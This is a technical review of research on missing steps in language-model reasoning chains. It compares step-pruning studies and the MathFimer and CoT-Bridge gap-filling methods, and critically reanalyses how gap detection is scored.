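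$$\text{Attainability}(T) = 1 - \frac{\text{PPL}(T \mid x) - \text{PPL}(o \mid x)}{\text{PPL}(a \mid x) - \text{PPL}(o \mid x)}$$

The original chain scores 1 and the bare answer scores 0. Suppose the original chain has a perplexity of 2 and the bare answer a perplexity of 12. A shortened chain with a perplexity of 4 then scores 1 − 2/10 = 0.8.

Both scores have to be at least 0.8. For attainability, this means the jumps in the shortened chain can't be very unlikely under the model on average, although a chain with one unlikely jump could still pass if it also has many easy moves.

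The researchers removed steps one at a time and put a step back if either score dropped too low. Trying every possible combination would take far too long, so the result isn't guaranteed to be the shortest chain that passes. The order of removal matters, and they compared three ways of choosing it:

| Order of removal | Share of steps left |
| --- | --- |
| Least influential first, judged from the model's internal activity | 18% to 31% |
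| Random | 22% to 33% |
| Least important first, judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro from the text | 31% to 43% |

The ranges cover the five models and both sets of problems. A model typically needed only about a quarter of its steps, and even this understates how many could be removed. The percentages are shares of the shortest opening part of the chain that was enough for a correct answer, so they exclude everything the model wrote after that point. The researchers had also already removed any step that gave the answer away.

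Random order did almost as well as the best method, and for one model it did better on one set of problems. This suggests that a chain usually contains many subsets of steps that are good enough, rather than one essential core. For example, if a chain calculates the same number twice, either calculation can be removed, but not both. Nikankin and colleagues also found that removing a single step often had no measurable effect, as one would expect with this much overlap.

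Gemini's poor result is a reason for caution about using a model to judge which steps a chain needs. When the researchers asked Gemini to sort steps directly into removable and important ones, its accuracy was 60% or less, compared with 50% for guessing. A small classifier that read the reasoning model's internal activity reached about 80% or more. The text of a step apparently contains only part of the information about whether the reasoning model depends on it.

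These results don't show that a student model could learn from a quarter of a chain, because Nikankin and colleagues did not train any models on the shortened chains. They mention this as a promising next step. The models they tested could already reason and fill in the missing steps. A student trained on the shortened chains would have to learn to fill in those steps, and might also learn to write equally short chains for problems that need longer ones.

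### Steps that matter for a short time

Some methods let a model write a step in full and then delete it. *HybridThinker* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to compress each finished step into nine special tokens, which store a summary of the step in the model's working memory. The full step stays available while the model writes the next three steps, whereas an earlier method, LightThinker, deletes it as soon as the summary exists.

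| Average accuracy on four tests | Nothing deleted | Step deleted at once (LightThinker) | Step kept for three more steps (HybridThinker) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.78 | 62.94 | 68.78 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 68.99 | 64.25 | 66.98 |

Immediate deletion lowered scores by five or six points, and a short delay recovered all of the loss for Qwen and more than half for the other model. Qwen's full recovery is partly luck, because HybridThinker gained 10.6 points over deleting nothing on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and lost 7.9 points on BBH, a collection of varied reasoning tasks. The two methods also differ in how they train the model. For HybridThinker, the researchers hide some of the recent steps at random during training, because a model that could always see them would rely on them and not learn to use the summaries.

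Liu and colleagues attribute the loss from deleting a step immediately to missing details, such as exact numbers and conditions, that the next step needs and a summary can blur. This gives some practical support for judging a step mainly against the text just before it, even though a strict test of adjacent pairs fails in principle. But in their method the model still writes every step and always keeps a summary, so the results show how long a step must stay available, not whether the model can skip writing it.

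### Fewer steps in code reasoning

Programming tasks allow a different kind of omission, in which a plan can leave out something the program has to do. In *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025) gave 100 programming tasks to six reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When a model solved a task, they asked it to solve it again with fewer and fewer steps, and recorded the largest cut after which it still succeeded.

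Cuts of 10% to 30% often did no harm on ordinary tasks, but most models failed hard tasks after the smallest cut. The result for hard tasks rests on very few cases, because only 14 of the 100 tasks were hard and each model had solved only two to five of them.

The percentages are also imprecise because the chains averaged only about six steps, and removing even one step from a six-step chain cuts it by 17%. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which tolerated cuts well on ordinary tasks, also wrote the longest chains, at 8.2 and 7.4 steps, so removing one step was a smaller cut for them. Some of the failures may also be unrelated to the missing steps. The experiment included only tasks that a model had solved once, and a model that solves a task half the time will often fail on a second attempt, regardless of the chain's length.

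In one case, a model failed a task it had previously solved when it was asked to use four steps instead of seven. The task involved reading a JSON file, processing its contents and writing the result to a new file. The shorter plan left out reading the input, writing the output and returning the new file's location. These were parts of the task itself rather than links between ideas, and the program omitted them too.

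Xue and colleagues conclude that small cuts are often safe when the original chain already covers the task's requirements, because the cuts then remove redundant material. If a chain misses a requirement, adding steps helps only if they address it. When they asked models to retry failed tasks with chains 10% to 100% longer, success rates rose at some lengths and fell at others.

Their human ratings suggest that a chain can safely lose steps when some of its steps are redundant. Redundancy fits the ratings better than coverage does. Twenty-one graduate students judged what share of the requirements each chain addressed (its coverage) and what share of its steps contributed to the solution. Gemini 2.5 Flash tolerated cuts best on ordinary tasks, yet it had the lowest average coverage, 0.83. It also had the lowest share of useful steps, 0.80, compared with 0.92 or more for every other model.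 DeepSeek-R1 covered 0.99 of the requirements but failed after smaller cuts. This comparison is rough because the ratings include tasks that the models failed.

The study's term "completeness" can also mislead, because it refers to coverage of requirements. Completeness problems affected 44.5% of the 600 chains, most often because a chain ignored unusual inputs such as empty files. Unjustified jumps between steps fall under faulty logic, a separate category that affected 7.5% of chains in total. A model trained only to fill gaps between steps would therefore miss most of the problems in these chains.

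### Solving problems without visible reasoning

The extreme case is a model that writes no intermediate steps. After training on answers alone, Llama3.1-8B solved fewer than one in five grade-school problems this way at its best checkpoint.

If a model can solve a problem without a chain, a gap in its own chain may do no harm. Nikankin and colleagues therefore excluded every problem that a model answered correctly without a chain in at least two of five attempts. With a stronger model, fewer problems would probably remain to study.

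However, a strong model's students don't automatically gain its ability. A teacher that can do more of its reasoning without writing it down may leave larger gaps in its solutions, and a small student would learn only from what is written. The gaps could then harm students more even as they matter less to the teacher.

### Redundancy, strength and timing

Three differences between these experiments could explain why their results seem to conflict: how redundant the chains were, how capable the model was, and whether steps were deleted before or after training.

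Redundancy is the best-supported explanation for why deleting steps does more harm in some cases than in others. Li and colleagues trained the same student models on the same problems with chains from two teachers, and deletion did much more damage to one teacher's chains than to the other's. Redundancy also explains why Xu and colleagues found large losses, since their solutions were short and had few redundant lines.

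There is less evidence on whether the learner's strength matters. Deleting steps from gpt-oss chains still harmed the student when it was Qwen2.5-32B, which has four times as many parameters as Qwen3-8B. But both models are much stronger at mathematics than the Llama model that Xu and colleagues used, and nobody in these studies trained a weak and a strong student on the same textbook solutions with steps removed.

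The sharpest contrast is between a student that loses 20 points or more when three lines are missing and a model that can do without three quarters of its steps. The results differ because the steps are removed at different times. The student is missing them during training, so it has to learn from what remains and then writes in the same style, while the other model already has the ability and needs only enough text to reach one particular answer.

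These explanations don't establish how much the gaps that authors actually leave harm a model. A better test would start with one set of complete solutions and make two shortened versions. The first would omit steps that later steps rely on, which could be identified with a method like Mukherjee and colleagues' search for premises. The second would omit the same amount of text, but only text that nothing relies on. Two identical student models would then be trained, one on each version. To separate poor learning from a habit of writing too little, the researchers could have both students continue from the opening of a complete solution and see whether the difference between them shrinks.

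## How models are trained to find and fill gaps

Training a repair model requires examples of gaps paired with the missing text. The easiest way to make them is to remove a step from a finished solution. The gap's location and the missing text are then already known, so nobody has to label them by hand.

The two main designs both get their training data this way, and three researchers worked on both. *MathFimer* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write a step between every pair of neighbouring steps and relies on a filter to remove repetitions. CoT-Bridge reads the whole solution once and must both find and fill the gaps.

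### MathFimer: fill every position, then filter

MathFimer takes its idea and its name from "fill-in-the-middle" (FIM), a technique that programming tools use to complete code in the middle of a file. A language model writes from left to right and can't look ahead, so developers reorder the text. The model reads what comes before the gap, then what comes after it, and writes the middle last.

Yan and colleagues built their training set, NuminaMath-FIM, from 853,000 NuminaMath solutions:

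1. Split a solution into steps.
2. Pick one step and hide it.
3. Use the question, the steps before the hidden one and the steps after it as the input, and the hidden step as the target.
4. Make three such examples from each solution.

This gives about 2.5 million examples. The researchers used them to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematical model with 7 billion parameters, and computed the loss on the hidden step only:

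$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(h_t \mid x, B, A, h_1, \dots, h_{t-1})$$

Here h₁, h₂ and so on are the tokens of the hidden step, x is the question, B is the text before the step and A is the text after it. The model takes B and A as input but is not trained to generate them.

Suppose the hidden step is Bridge 2 of the full dice solution, which counts the 15 possible sums. The model is given the question, the pigeonhole principle, the range from 2 to 16 and the later line with "15 + 1 = 16", and has to write the count. The later line makes the task much easier because it shows that the missing step must produce 15. It also creates a risk that the model will write a sentence that ends in 15 without a good reason for it.

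MathFimer expands a solution by running once for each pair of adjacent steps and proposing a step to go between them. It does not check whether a step is missing. Every training example had a missing step, so the model could not learn when no step is needed.

When no step is missing, a model may simply write the next step early. Yan and colleagues therefore discard any output whose similarity to the next step is above 0.8, where 1 means identical. In the short dice solution, the last two steps are "it takes 15 + 1 = 16 throws" and "the answer is 16". The filter would probably remove "so the answer is 16 throws" if the model proposed it between them. But it would keep "with only 15 throws, all the sums could be different", because that looks nothing like the next step. This sentence is true and some readers would welcome it, but the solution was not missing a step there.

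The rule also compares the output only with the next step, so a proposal that rewords the previous one can get through.

Training also differs from use in the size of the gap. During training, the steps on either side of the gap were originally two places apart. In use, they are consecutive, so the model has to insert a step smaller than those the original author wrote. This pushes it towards finer detail than its training data contains, which suits the aim of expanding solutions but makes most of its work in use unlike its training.

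### How CoT-Bridge's training data is made

Xu and colleagues call their dataset ScaleQM+. They made it from ScaleQuestMath as follows:

1. Split each solution at its blank lines and keep it only if it has at least six steps.
2. With probability 0.2, leave the solution whole.
3. Otherwise remove one or two steps, or between one and three if the solution has more than ten. Never remove the last step. The first step can go.
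4. Renumber the remaining steps, with the question as Step 0.
5. Record where the removed steps belong, and keep their text as the reference answer.

The resulting dataset has 588,000 training examples and another 10,000 held out for testing. Anyone reproducing it has to choose how often to remove one, two or three steps, and the simplest choice is to remove each number equally often.

Most of these rules have stated reasons. Finding the gap is trivial in a very short solution. If a solution has two steps and the last one has to stay, the only possible gap is right after the question. Removing too many steps leaves too little context. A model given a solution that has lost four of its six steps is practically writing a new one from the final answer. The first step can be removed so that the model learns to plan a solution, and some solutions are left whole so that it learns not to pad complete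 ones.

The six-step minimum excludes about four in ten of ScaleQuestMath's million solutions, assuming each solution could give only one example. It would exclude even the full dice solution, which has five steps after the question.

### A worked example

The question and solution below are an invented example. The solution has eight steps, so the rules allow one or two deletions. Steps 3 and 6 are deleted here.

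| Original step | Text | New number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or by 3? | 0 |
| 1 | Count the multiples of 2 and the multiples of 3, then subtract the numbers counted twice. | 1 |
| 2 | There are 50 multiples of 2. | 2 |
| 3 | There are 33 multiples of 3. | removed |
| 4 | The numbers counted twice are the multiples of 6. | 3 |
| 5 | There are 16 multiples of 6. | 4 |
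| 6 | The two counts add up to 50 + 33 = 83. | removed |
| 7 | Subtracting the overlap gives 83 − 16 = 67. | 5 |
| 8 | The answer is 67. | 6 |

The model receives the shortened solution with the new numbers. It has to find every place where a step is missing, state which two consecutive steps the missing one goes between, and write the step in full. The correct reply, slightly abridged, is:

```
Missing Step 1
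Place: between Step 2 and Step 3
Text: There are 33 multiples of 3.

Missing Step 2
Place: between Step 4 and Step 5
Text: The two counts add up to 50 + 33 = 83.
```

If no steps were removed from a solution, the correct reply is "No missing steps." The model's first word, either "Missing" or "No", therefore determines whether it reports a gap.

Xu and colleagues trained CoT-Bridge from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the same starting model used for MathFimer. They made one pass through the data in batches of 1,024 examples, or about 574 updates. They considered one pass enough because there was a lot of data and the aim was to teach the model what a complete solution looks like, not new mathematics. The model gives the location of a gap and the missing text in the same reply, so ordinary supervised fine-tuning trains both at once. But only a few tokens of each reply give the location, and a mistake in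 them adds little to the loss compared with a whole step of badly predicted text.

### Giving the model the position

Xu and colleagues also trained CoT-Bridge-Random, a variant that fills gaps without having to find them. Its input includes a sentence giving the position of the missing step, such as between Step 2 and Step 3, and it outputs only the missing text. The given position is always correct during training.

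The name comes from how the researchers later ran it on MetaMathQA and NuminaMath-CoT, at randomly chosen positions. If student models trained on those solutions did as well as student models trained on CoT-Bridge's, finding the gaps would have no benefit beyond that of adding text anywhere.

This variant does nearly the same job as MathFimer, since both write a step at a place chosen for them. They also share a weakness: the model is told that a step is missing, so it has to produce one even where the solution is already complete. Xu and colleagues tried running the variant at every position and removing repetitive output with a similarity threshold, which is close to MathFimer's procedure. They rejected this as a practical method because it took a lot of computation, left a lot of redundant text, and depended heavily on the threshold.

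### Prompting a general model

Researchers can also prompt a general-purpose model with a description of the task instead of training one to do it. Xu and colleagues did this with the 7-billion-parameter and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct.

Prompting needs no dataset and is easy to change. A developer who wants solutions for a weaker reader can describe that reader in the prompt, as *Learning What to Learn* does when it has a model expand jumps for small language models. CoT-Bridge instead learns from its training data which steps a complete solution needs, so changing that standard means building a new dataset and training again.

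But a general model also brings its own idea of how much detail is enough. The counts that Xu and colleagues give for each repaired dataset work out to these averages:

| Repair model | Steps added per MetaMathQA solution | Steps added per NuminaMath-CoT solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CoT-Bridge | 1.80 | 1.90 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct-72B, prompted | 1.01 | 1.73 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct-7B, prompted | 0.84 | 1.58 |

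On MetaMathQA, CoT-Bridge added nearly twice as many steps as the larger general model. The counts alone don't show whether CoT-Bridge found gaps that the others missed or added unnecessary steps.

There is some reason to suspect the second. If Xu and colleagues chose each possible number of deletions equally often, the average training example, counting solutions left whole, was missing 1.2 steps for solutions of up to ten steps and 1.6 for longer ones. CoT-Bridge added more steps per solution than that to both datasets. Four out of five of its training examples had at least one step missing, so it is probably biased toward predicting a gap. The two datasets could still have more gaps than ScaleQM+, as Xu and colleagues' description of them suggests.

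### Repairing a whole dataset

Once trained, CoT-Bridge repairs a dataset with one run per solution. The check for invalid positions below is a sensible precaution that doesn't come from Xu and colleagues.

```
for each question and solution in the dataset:
    steps = [question] + split(solution, separator)
    N = number of the last step
    reply = repair_model(instructions, numbered(steps))

    if reply is "No missing steps":
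        save the solution unchanged
        continue with the next solution

    repairs = list of (k, text) pairs read from the reply,
              where text belongs between Step k and Step k+1
    drop every repair with k < 0 or k > N - 1

    repaired = []
    for k from 0 to N:
        if k > 0:
            add steps[k] to repaired
        add every text whose position is k, in the order given

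    save the question with join(repaired, separator)
```

The procedure builds a new list because all the positions refer to the numbering in the model's input. Inserting the steps into the old list one by one, from the front, would shift everything after the first insertion. In the worked example, the line with 50 + 33 = 83 would then be one place too early, before the count of the multiples of 6.

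Steps are separated by a line break in MetaMathQA and by a blank line in NuminaMath-CoT. CoT-Bridge was trained on solutions split at blank lines, so the steps in MetaMathQA are often smaller than those in its training data. MetaMathQA solutions can also have fewer steps than any in ScaleQM+, where at least four remain after the deletions. Fine-tuned models often work well despite such differences, but both make CoT-Bridge's results on its own test set less reliable for predicting its behaviour on MetaMathQA.

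MathFimer runs once for each pair of adjacent steps instead of once per solution, and it cannot output "No missing steps". The similarity filter then decides which of the proposed steps to insert. On a second pass, CoT-Bridge can output "No missing steps" for the solution it repaired, while MathFimer would propose steps for every pair again, including the new pairs, and only the filter could stop the solution from growing.

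### What each design costs to run

Yan and colleagues present MathFimer as a way to expand solutions without a stronger outside model or a lot of computation. CoT-Bridge should need even less computation, since it runs once per solution and writes only the steps it predicts are missing.

To estimate the difference roughly, suppose the question and eight steps are each 50 tokens long, and CoT-Bridge finds two gaps using instructions that take 200 tokens.

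| Method | Runs | Tokens read | Tokens written | Computation relative to CoT-Bridge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoT-Bridge | 1 | 650 | about 130 | 1 |
| MathFimer | 8 | 3,600 | 400 | about 5 |
| Prompted 72-billion-parameter model | 1 | 650 | about 130 | about 10 |

The last column assumes that work per token is proportional to the number of parameters. MathFimer reads the whole solution again for every pair of steps, so the number of tokens it reads grows with the square of the number of steps. At 16 steps it would read 13,600 tokens, compared with 1,050 for CoT-Bridge. It also must generate each proposal before the filter can discard it.

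At eight steps per solution, repairing NuminaMath-CoT would take MathFimer nearly 7 million runs and CoT-Bridge 859,000. A laboratory that trains models can manage either, and a dataset needs repairing only once. The difference matters more when repairing solutions several times, for example with different levels of detail for different students.

CoT-Bridge can't fill a gap it fails to detect. MathFimer's extra runs avoid this problem by trying a new step at every position, so MathFimer can miss a gap only if it generates a bad step or the filter removes a good one.

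### What the labels assume about the source

Any gap that a ScaleQuestMath solution had before the deletions is wrongly labeled complete. In the worked example, the shortened solution has six pairs of adjacent steps, two labeled "gap" and four labeled complete. If one of those four was already missing a step in the original solution, CoT-Bridge learns not to fill that kind of gap. These errors don't average out, because models wrote all the ScaleQuestMath solutions and probably skip similar steps each time. CoT-Bridge would then miss the same kinds of gaps in every dataset it repairs.

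MathFimer's training solutions come from NuminaMath, which appears less complete as a source. It is one of the two datasets that Xu and colleagues set out to repair, and CoT-Bridge later added 1.6 million steps to it. Natural gaps in this data can't train MathFimer to ignore gaps, because it doesn't learn where gaps are, but it does learn from NuminaMath how large a step should be.

CoT-Bridge seems to have learned a style as well as a level of detail. If every step except the last was equally likely to be deleted, first steps made up at most a fifth of the deletions in its training data, because each solution had at least five such steps. But 43% of the steps it added to NuminaMath-CoT were opening steps. Solutions in ScaleQuestMath may usually begin with a plan, as the one about the coloured balls does, while the exam and forum solutions in NuminaMath often go straight to the calculation.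 A model trained on the first kind would treat a missing plan as a gap. If so, part of the repair is a change of style, though the added plans may still help a student.

### Whether the deleted step was needed

Neither design checks whether removing a step makes the solution worse. *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), a study of shortened chains for distillation, suggests that many steps can be removed with little effect. It compared three ways of scoring steps for deletion. Two use the probabilities that a model assigns to the text, and the third, LLMLingua2, is a tool for compressing prompts. Student models reached similar accuracy with all three. The methods agreed on 70% to 80% of the steps to keep but disagreed substantially about which to delete. The study concludes that chains have a core of important steps and a remainder that is "peripheral and interchangeable".

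Some of that agreement is expected by chance. If two methods each kept 80% of the steps at random, the steps both kept would make up about 67% of the steps either kept. The similar accuracy is better evidence, but it concerns what a student needs to get answers right, not whether the written argument is complete.

When a deleted step is peripheral, CoT-Bridge learns to insert something inessential. A developer could reduce this by testing each deletion before using it as a training example, for instance with the importance score from *Learning What to Learn*. Yu and colleagues measure more directly whether the result depends on a given set of steps, by having a model continue from them to a final answer. Either test would require at least one extra model run per deletion, which seems reasonable for better labels on about 588,000 examples.

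### Where the missing step belongs

A deleted step can be necessary and still be labelled with the wrong position. In the worked example, the label places the count of the multiples of 3 between new Steps 2 and 3 because the author put it there. But new Step 3 is about the multiples of 6 and doesn't use the number 33. The argument first breaks at new Step 5, where 83 appears. A repair model could put both missing lines between new Steps 4 and 5 and produce a complete, easy-to-follow solution, but it would match only one of the two labelled positions.

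So the labels record where an author wrote something, while the completeness test V is supposed to mark where a reader gets stuck. These places are the same when each step builds directly on the one before, but differ in solutions that collect several facts and combine them later, as this one does. The loss also depends on wording, so a good explanation in different words gets a higher loss than a close copy of the reference text.

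### Deleted steps and steps that nobody wrote

Random deletion doesn't target obvious steps, which human authors tend to skip, and it also leaves traces. In the shortened worked example, "83 − 16" uses a number that no longer appears anywhere else, because the author wrote that line when the missing step was still on the page. Someone who skips a step while writing often words the next one to fit the gap, perhaps with "clearly" or "it follows that", which leaves less for a model to notice.

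CoT-Bridge may therefore have learned partly to spot references to missing text. This would work well on ScaleQM+ and less well on real solutions. The short dice solution shows that the skill can carry over, since it uses a 15 that no earlier step introduces. A solution that jumps from one formula to a much later one, with every symbol defined, would be a harder test.

Other researchers have chosen deletions to imitate the gaps a particular kind of author leaves. *LeanTutor* (2026), a project to build a mathematics tutor, simulates flawed student proofs by deleting one step near the end of a correct proof. In proofs with more than four steps, its algorithm removes one of the three steps before the last. In proofs of two or three steps, it always removes the second, which in a two-step proof is the conclusion. It never deletes the first step, whereas CoT-Bridge's rules deliberately allow this.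 Repair models trained on these two sets of deletions would learn different patterns of where gaps usually occur.

A dataset can also use gaps that authors left in their own writing, instead of gaps made by deleting steps. *ProofGap* (2026) takes textbook solutions to 3,015 exercises in mathematical analysis and turns their individual steps into 26,116 small formal statements for a model to prove, nearly nine per exercise. Each gap consists of what a proof checker requires beyond what the textbook states. The Lean version includes correct proofs, so it could be used for training as well as testing. However, the dataset doesn't show which gaps would trouble a reader. A proof checker requires detail even for steps that any student of analysis would follow at once, and writing out all 26,116 proofs in prose would make the textbook unreadable.

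### Training against a checker

Both designs train a model to copy the deleted step. Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Imbuing Large Language Models with Bidirectional Logic for Robust Chain Repair* that copying isn't enough, because a model can get a low loss with text that restates the previous step, or that reads smoothly but contains no argument. Their method also uses the fill-in-the-middle layout, but hides a run of three to seven steps instead of one. An example enters the training set only if a program can check the steps on both sides of the gap, using Lean for formal proofs and a Python evaluator for ordinary solutions from MATH.

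After this first stage, the model writes four candidate fillings for each hole, and the program sorts them into those that pass and those that fail. Cheng and colleagues then apply direct preference optimisation, a form of training that makes the preferred one of two texts more likely compared with the other. It maximises

$$\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-)}\right]\right)$$

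Here y₊ is a filling that passed, y₋ is one that failed, and π is the probability that a model assigns to a filling, given the question and the steps around the hole. The reference model π_ref is the model from the end of the first stage. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the preference counts. The model improves by raising the probability of fillings that passed, relative to π_ref, more than that of fillings that failed.

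About 312,000 candidates failed. The researchers sorted them by what went wrong:

| Reason for failure | Share |
| --- | --- |
| A necessary step was missing | 41% |
| The structure was right but a constant, operator or similar detail was wrong | 27% |
| The text didn't compile or run | 18% |
| The text used symbols that nothing had defined | 14% |

A model trained by imitation to fill gaps often left smaller gaps in the steps it wrote. The gaps here are wide, and a single missing step leaves less room for this problem. Still, neither MathFimer nor CoT-Bridge includes a training stage that would discourage it.

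The finished system, which drafts a solution and then repairs it, scored 53.7% on the hardest level of MATH problems after training with wide holes and 51.8% after training with holes of at most one step. Hiding only a single step, as MathFimer does, may therefore make the training too easy, but a two-point difference between two training runs is weak evidence.

The choice of checker mattered more. When GPT-4o replaced the program in picking the better fillings, accuracy fell to 46.2%, below the 49.8% that the model reached without a second stage. This is a reason for caution about using a language model to grade repairs during training.

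A program such as a Python evaluator can confirm that 83 − 16 = 67, but not that the solution has explained why 16 should be subtracted. It is also little help with the gaps that CoT-Bridge looks for, because Cheng and colleagues' system starts a repair only after the checker has rejected a draft. A correct solution with a missing step will often pass unchanged.

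## How accurately gaps are found and filled

Xu and colleagues tested repair models on 10,000 ScaleQM+ examples they held out of training and compared the gaps each model predicted with the places where steps were missing.

### Scoring positions and text

Let G be the set of positions where a solution has gaps, and P the set of positions the model reports. Position 2 means "between Step 2 and Step 3". A true positive (TP) is a position in both G and P.

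$$\text{Precision} = \frac{TP}{|P|}, \qquad \text{Recall} = \frac{TP}{|G|}, \qquad \text{Redundancy} = \frac{|P| - TP}{|P|}$$

Precision is the share of reported gaps that are real, and redundancy is the share that are false. Recall is the share of real gaps that the model reports.

Suppose the true gaps are {2, 5} and the model reports {2, 4}. Only position 2 matches, so TP = 1 and all three measures equal 1/2. The report at position 4 gets no credit for being one place away from a real gap, even if the missing step would read just as well there.

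The overall score also covers the text. At each matched position, BERTScore compares the model's step with the deleted one. It measures similarity of meaning using the internal representations of RoBERTa-large, a language model. With t for the deleted text and t̂ for the model's text,

$$\text{Overall} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i=1}^{TP} \text{BERTScore}(\hat{t}_i, t_i)$$

If the text at position 2 has a similarity of 0.96, the overall score in the example is 0.96/2 = 0.48. A missed gap adds zero to the sum. A needless insertion doesn't lower the score, because the formula doesn't contain |P|.

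### Results on deleted steps

| Method | Precision | Recall | Reported redundancy | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoT-Bridge | 78.02 | 78.37 | 1.61 | 76.15 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct-72B, prompted | 33.99 | 33.64 | 33.73 | 31.12 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct-7B, prompted | 14.15 | 12.04 | 34.13 | 10.54 |
| A step at every position | 20.96 | 79.64 | 79.04 | 75.72 |

For the last row, Xu and colleagues used CoT-Bridge-Random, the variant that writes a step at any position it is given, to fill every position. Its overall score is within half a point of CoT-Bridge's, although about four in five of its insertions are in the wrong place. The overall score is therefore a poor way to rank repair models unless precision is reported with it.

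Dividing the overall score by recall gives roughly the average similarity at matched positions, which is 0.97 for CoT-Bridge, 0.93 for the 72-billion-parameter model and 0.88 for the smaller one. These values are close, so most of the difference in overall scores comes from how often each model finds the right position. BERTScore is also a weak check on arithmetic. "16 − 2 + 1 = 15" and "16 − 2 = 14" would probably get a high similarity score, but only one repairs the dice solution.

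The comparison with the prompted models gives CoT-Bridge an advantage, because it was trained on examples made from the same source and by the same deletion rules as the test examples. It could therefore learn where ScaleQuestMath solutions usually have a step and how they word it, while the prompted models had only the instructions. Some of the positions marked wrong for the prompted models may have been reasonable places for the missing text.

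Filtering did not fix the low precision of filling every position. When the researchers discarded proposals above a similarity threshold of 0.90, precision rose only to 24.81, while recall fell to 59.21. At a threshold of 0.80, precision was 7.47 and recall 8.65. A missing step often shares numbers and wording with its neighbours, so a similarity filter removes good steps along with repetitive ones. MathFimer's filter also uses 0.8, but the two thresholds may not be comparable, since Xu and colleagues don't specify their similarity measure.

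### The redundancy figures

The formulas make redundancy equal to 100% minus precision. The row for filling every position fits, since 100 − 20.96 = 79.04. But CoT-Bridge's redundancy is reported as 1.61% when it should be 21.98%, and the larger prompted model's is reported as 33.73% when it should be 66.01%. Xu and colleagues don't explain these differences in the latest version of their paper or in their conference slides.

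The way they averaged probably explains this, though that is inferred from the numbers. They may have computed each measure separately for every solution, counted it as zero where the formula divides by zero, and then taken the mean. A complete solution that a model correctly leaves alone would then score zero on every measure. Averaging one such solution with the {2, 5} example gives 25% each for precision, recall and redundancy. Precision and redundancy then add to 50%, which is the share of solutions where the model reported a gap.

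The 79.64% recall for filling every position is the best evidence that solutions with no deleted steps count as zero. A method that writes a step everywhere can't miss a gap, so its recall would otherwise be 100%. Xu and colleagues left each solution whole with probability 0.2, so about 80% of solutions had a deletion. If whole solutions count as zero, recall can't exceed that share.

Precision and redundancy sum to 100% when every position is filled, and the sum drops to 99.99%, 99.18%, 83.21% and 39.98% as the filter gets stricter. This drop is also what should happen if the filter leaves more and more solutions with no insertions.

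On this reading, the results look quite different:

| Method | Solutions with a reported gap | Precision in those solutions | Recall in solutions with a gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoT-Bridge | 79.6% | 98.0% | 98.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct-72B, prompted | 67.7% | 50.2% | 42.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct-7B, prompted | 48.3% | 29.3% | 15.1% |
| A step at every position | 100% | 21.0% | 100% |

CoT-Bridge would then be far more accurate than its headline scores suggest. It would also rarely report gaps in complete solutions. Each false alarm on a complete solution has a redundancy of 100%, so an average redundancy of 1.61% means there were at most 161 false alarms among roughly 2,036 complete solutions, or under 8%. Although four in five of its training examples had a gap, this test shows no sign that it reports gaps too often.

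An accuracy of 98% on exact positions is almost suspiciously high, because a missing fact can often go in more than one place. ScaleQuestMath solutions may follow a very predictable order, or the deletions may leave obvious traces in the remaining steps. Either would make the test easier than finding gaps in other people's writing.

### From deleted steps to natural gaps

Real datasets have no record of which steps are missing, so the only figures available are counts of the steps CoT-Bridge inserted. Xu and colleagues list about 709,000 insertions for the 395,000 solutions in MetaMathQA and 1.63 million for the 859,000 in NuminaMath-CoT. Both datasets average nearly two insertions per solution, which is within the range of one to three steps they removed from each damaged training example.

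Both datasets may really lack about two steps per solution. CoT-Bridge may instead have learned how many steps an incomplete solution usually lacks, and may report about that many whenever a solution looks incomplete. Its averages for the two datasets are similar even though the datasets differ a lot in difficulty and layout, which is some reason to suspect the second explanation. The prompted 72-billion-parameter model's averages were much further apart.

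If CoT-Bridge left more than nine in ten complete ScaleQuestMath solutions unchanged, it doesn't simply insert two steps into every solution. Something in the other datasets triggers the insertions, which could be missing reasoning or just a style unlike the one it learned to treat as complete. An average of 1.8 insertions per solution could also mean, for example, two in nearly every solution or four in somewhat less than half of them.

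Yan and colleagues report that one round of MathFimer expansion raised the average MetaMathQA solution from 8.81 steps to 16.57. That is nearly eight new steps, more than four times as many as CoT-Bridge added to the same data. The two numbers can't both be counts of gaps by the same standard, and MathFimer's wasn't meant to be one, because the method is designed to add detail.

Its later rounds confirm this. If the first round had filled the gaps, the next should have added fewer steps. But across three datasets, the number of steps grew by 81% to 88% in the first round and by an average of about 87% or 88% in each of the next two. After three rounds, the average MetaMathQA solution had 58.67 steps.

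Measuring precision and recall on natural gaps requires the set G for solutions that nobody has altered. *ProofGap* has mechanically checked gaps from textbook solutions, but those are gaps for a proof checker. Another option is to compare a solution with a fuller reference. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) defines a "miss rate", the share of a reference solution's steps that are absent from a model's solution, as judged by GPT-5. The average across seven models working without tools was 46.2%. The researchers acknowledge that the measure can penalise a valid solution that takes a different route, so many of the absent steps may not be gaps.

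Marking gaps by hand is difficult too, because experts accept things that an outsider would question. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) tested four checking methods on 21 AI-written proofs of research problems, of which experts judged 11 valid and 10 invalid. On average, the methods wrongly rejected between 2 and 3.67 of the 11 valid proofs. Sun's own method has a model write out each step in more detail and treats failure to do so as a sign of a gap or an error. It caught all 10 invalid proofs but rejected 3 valid ones.

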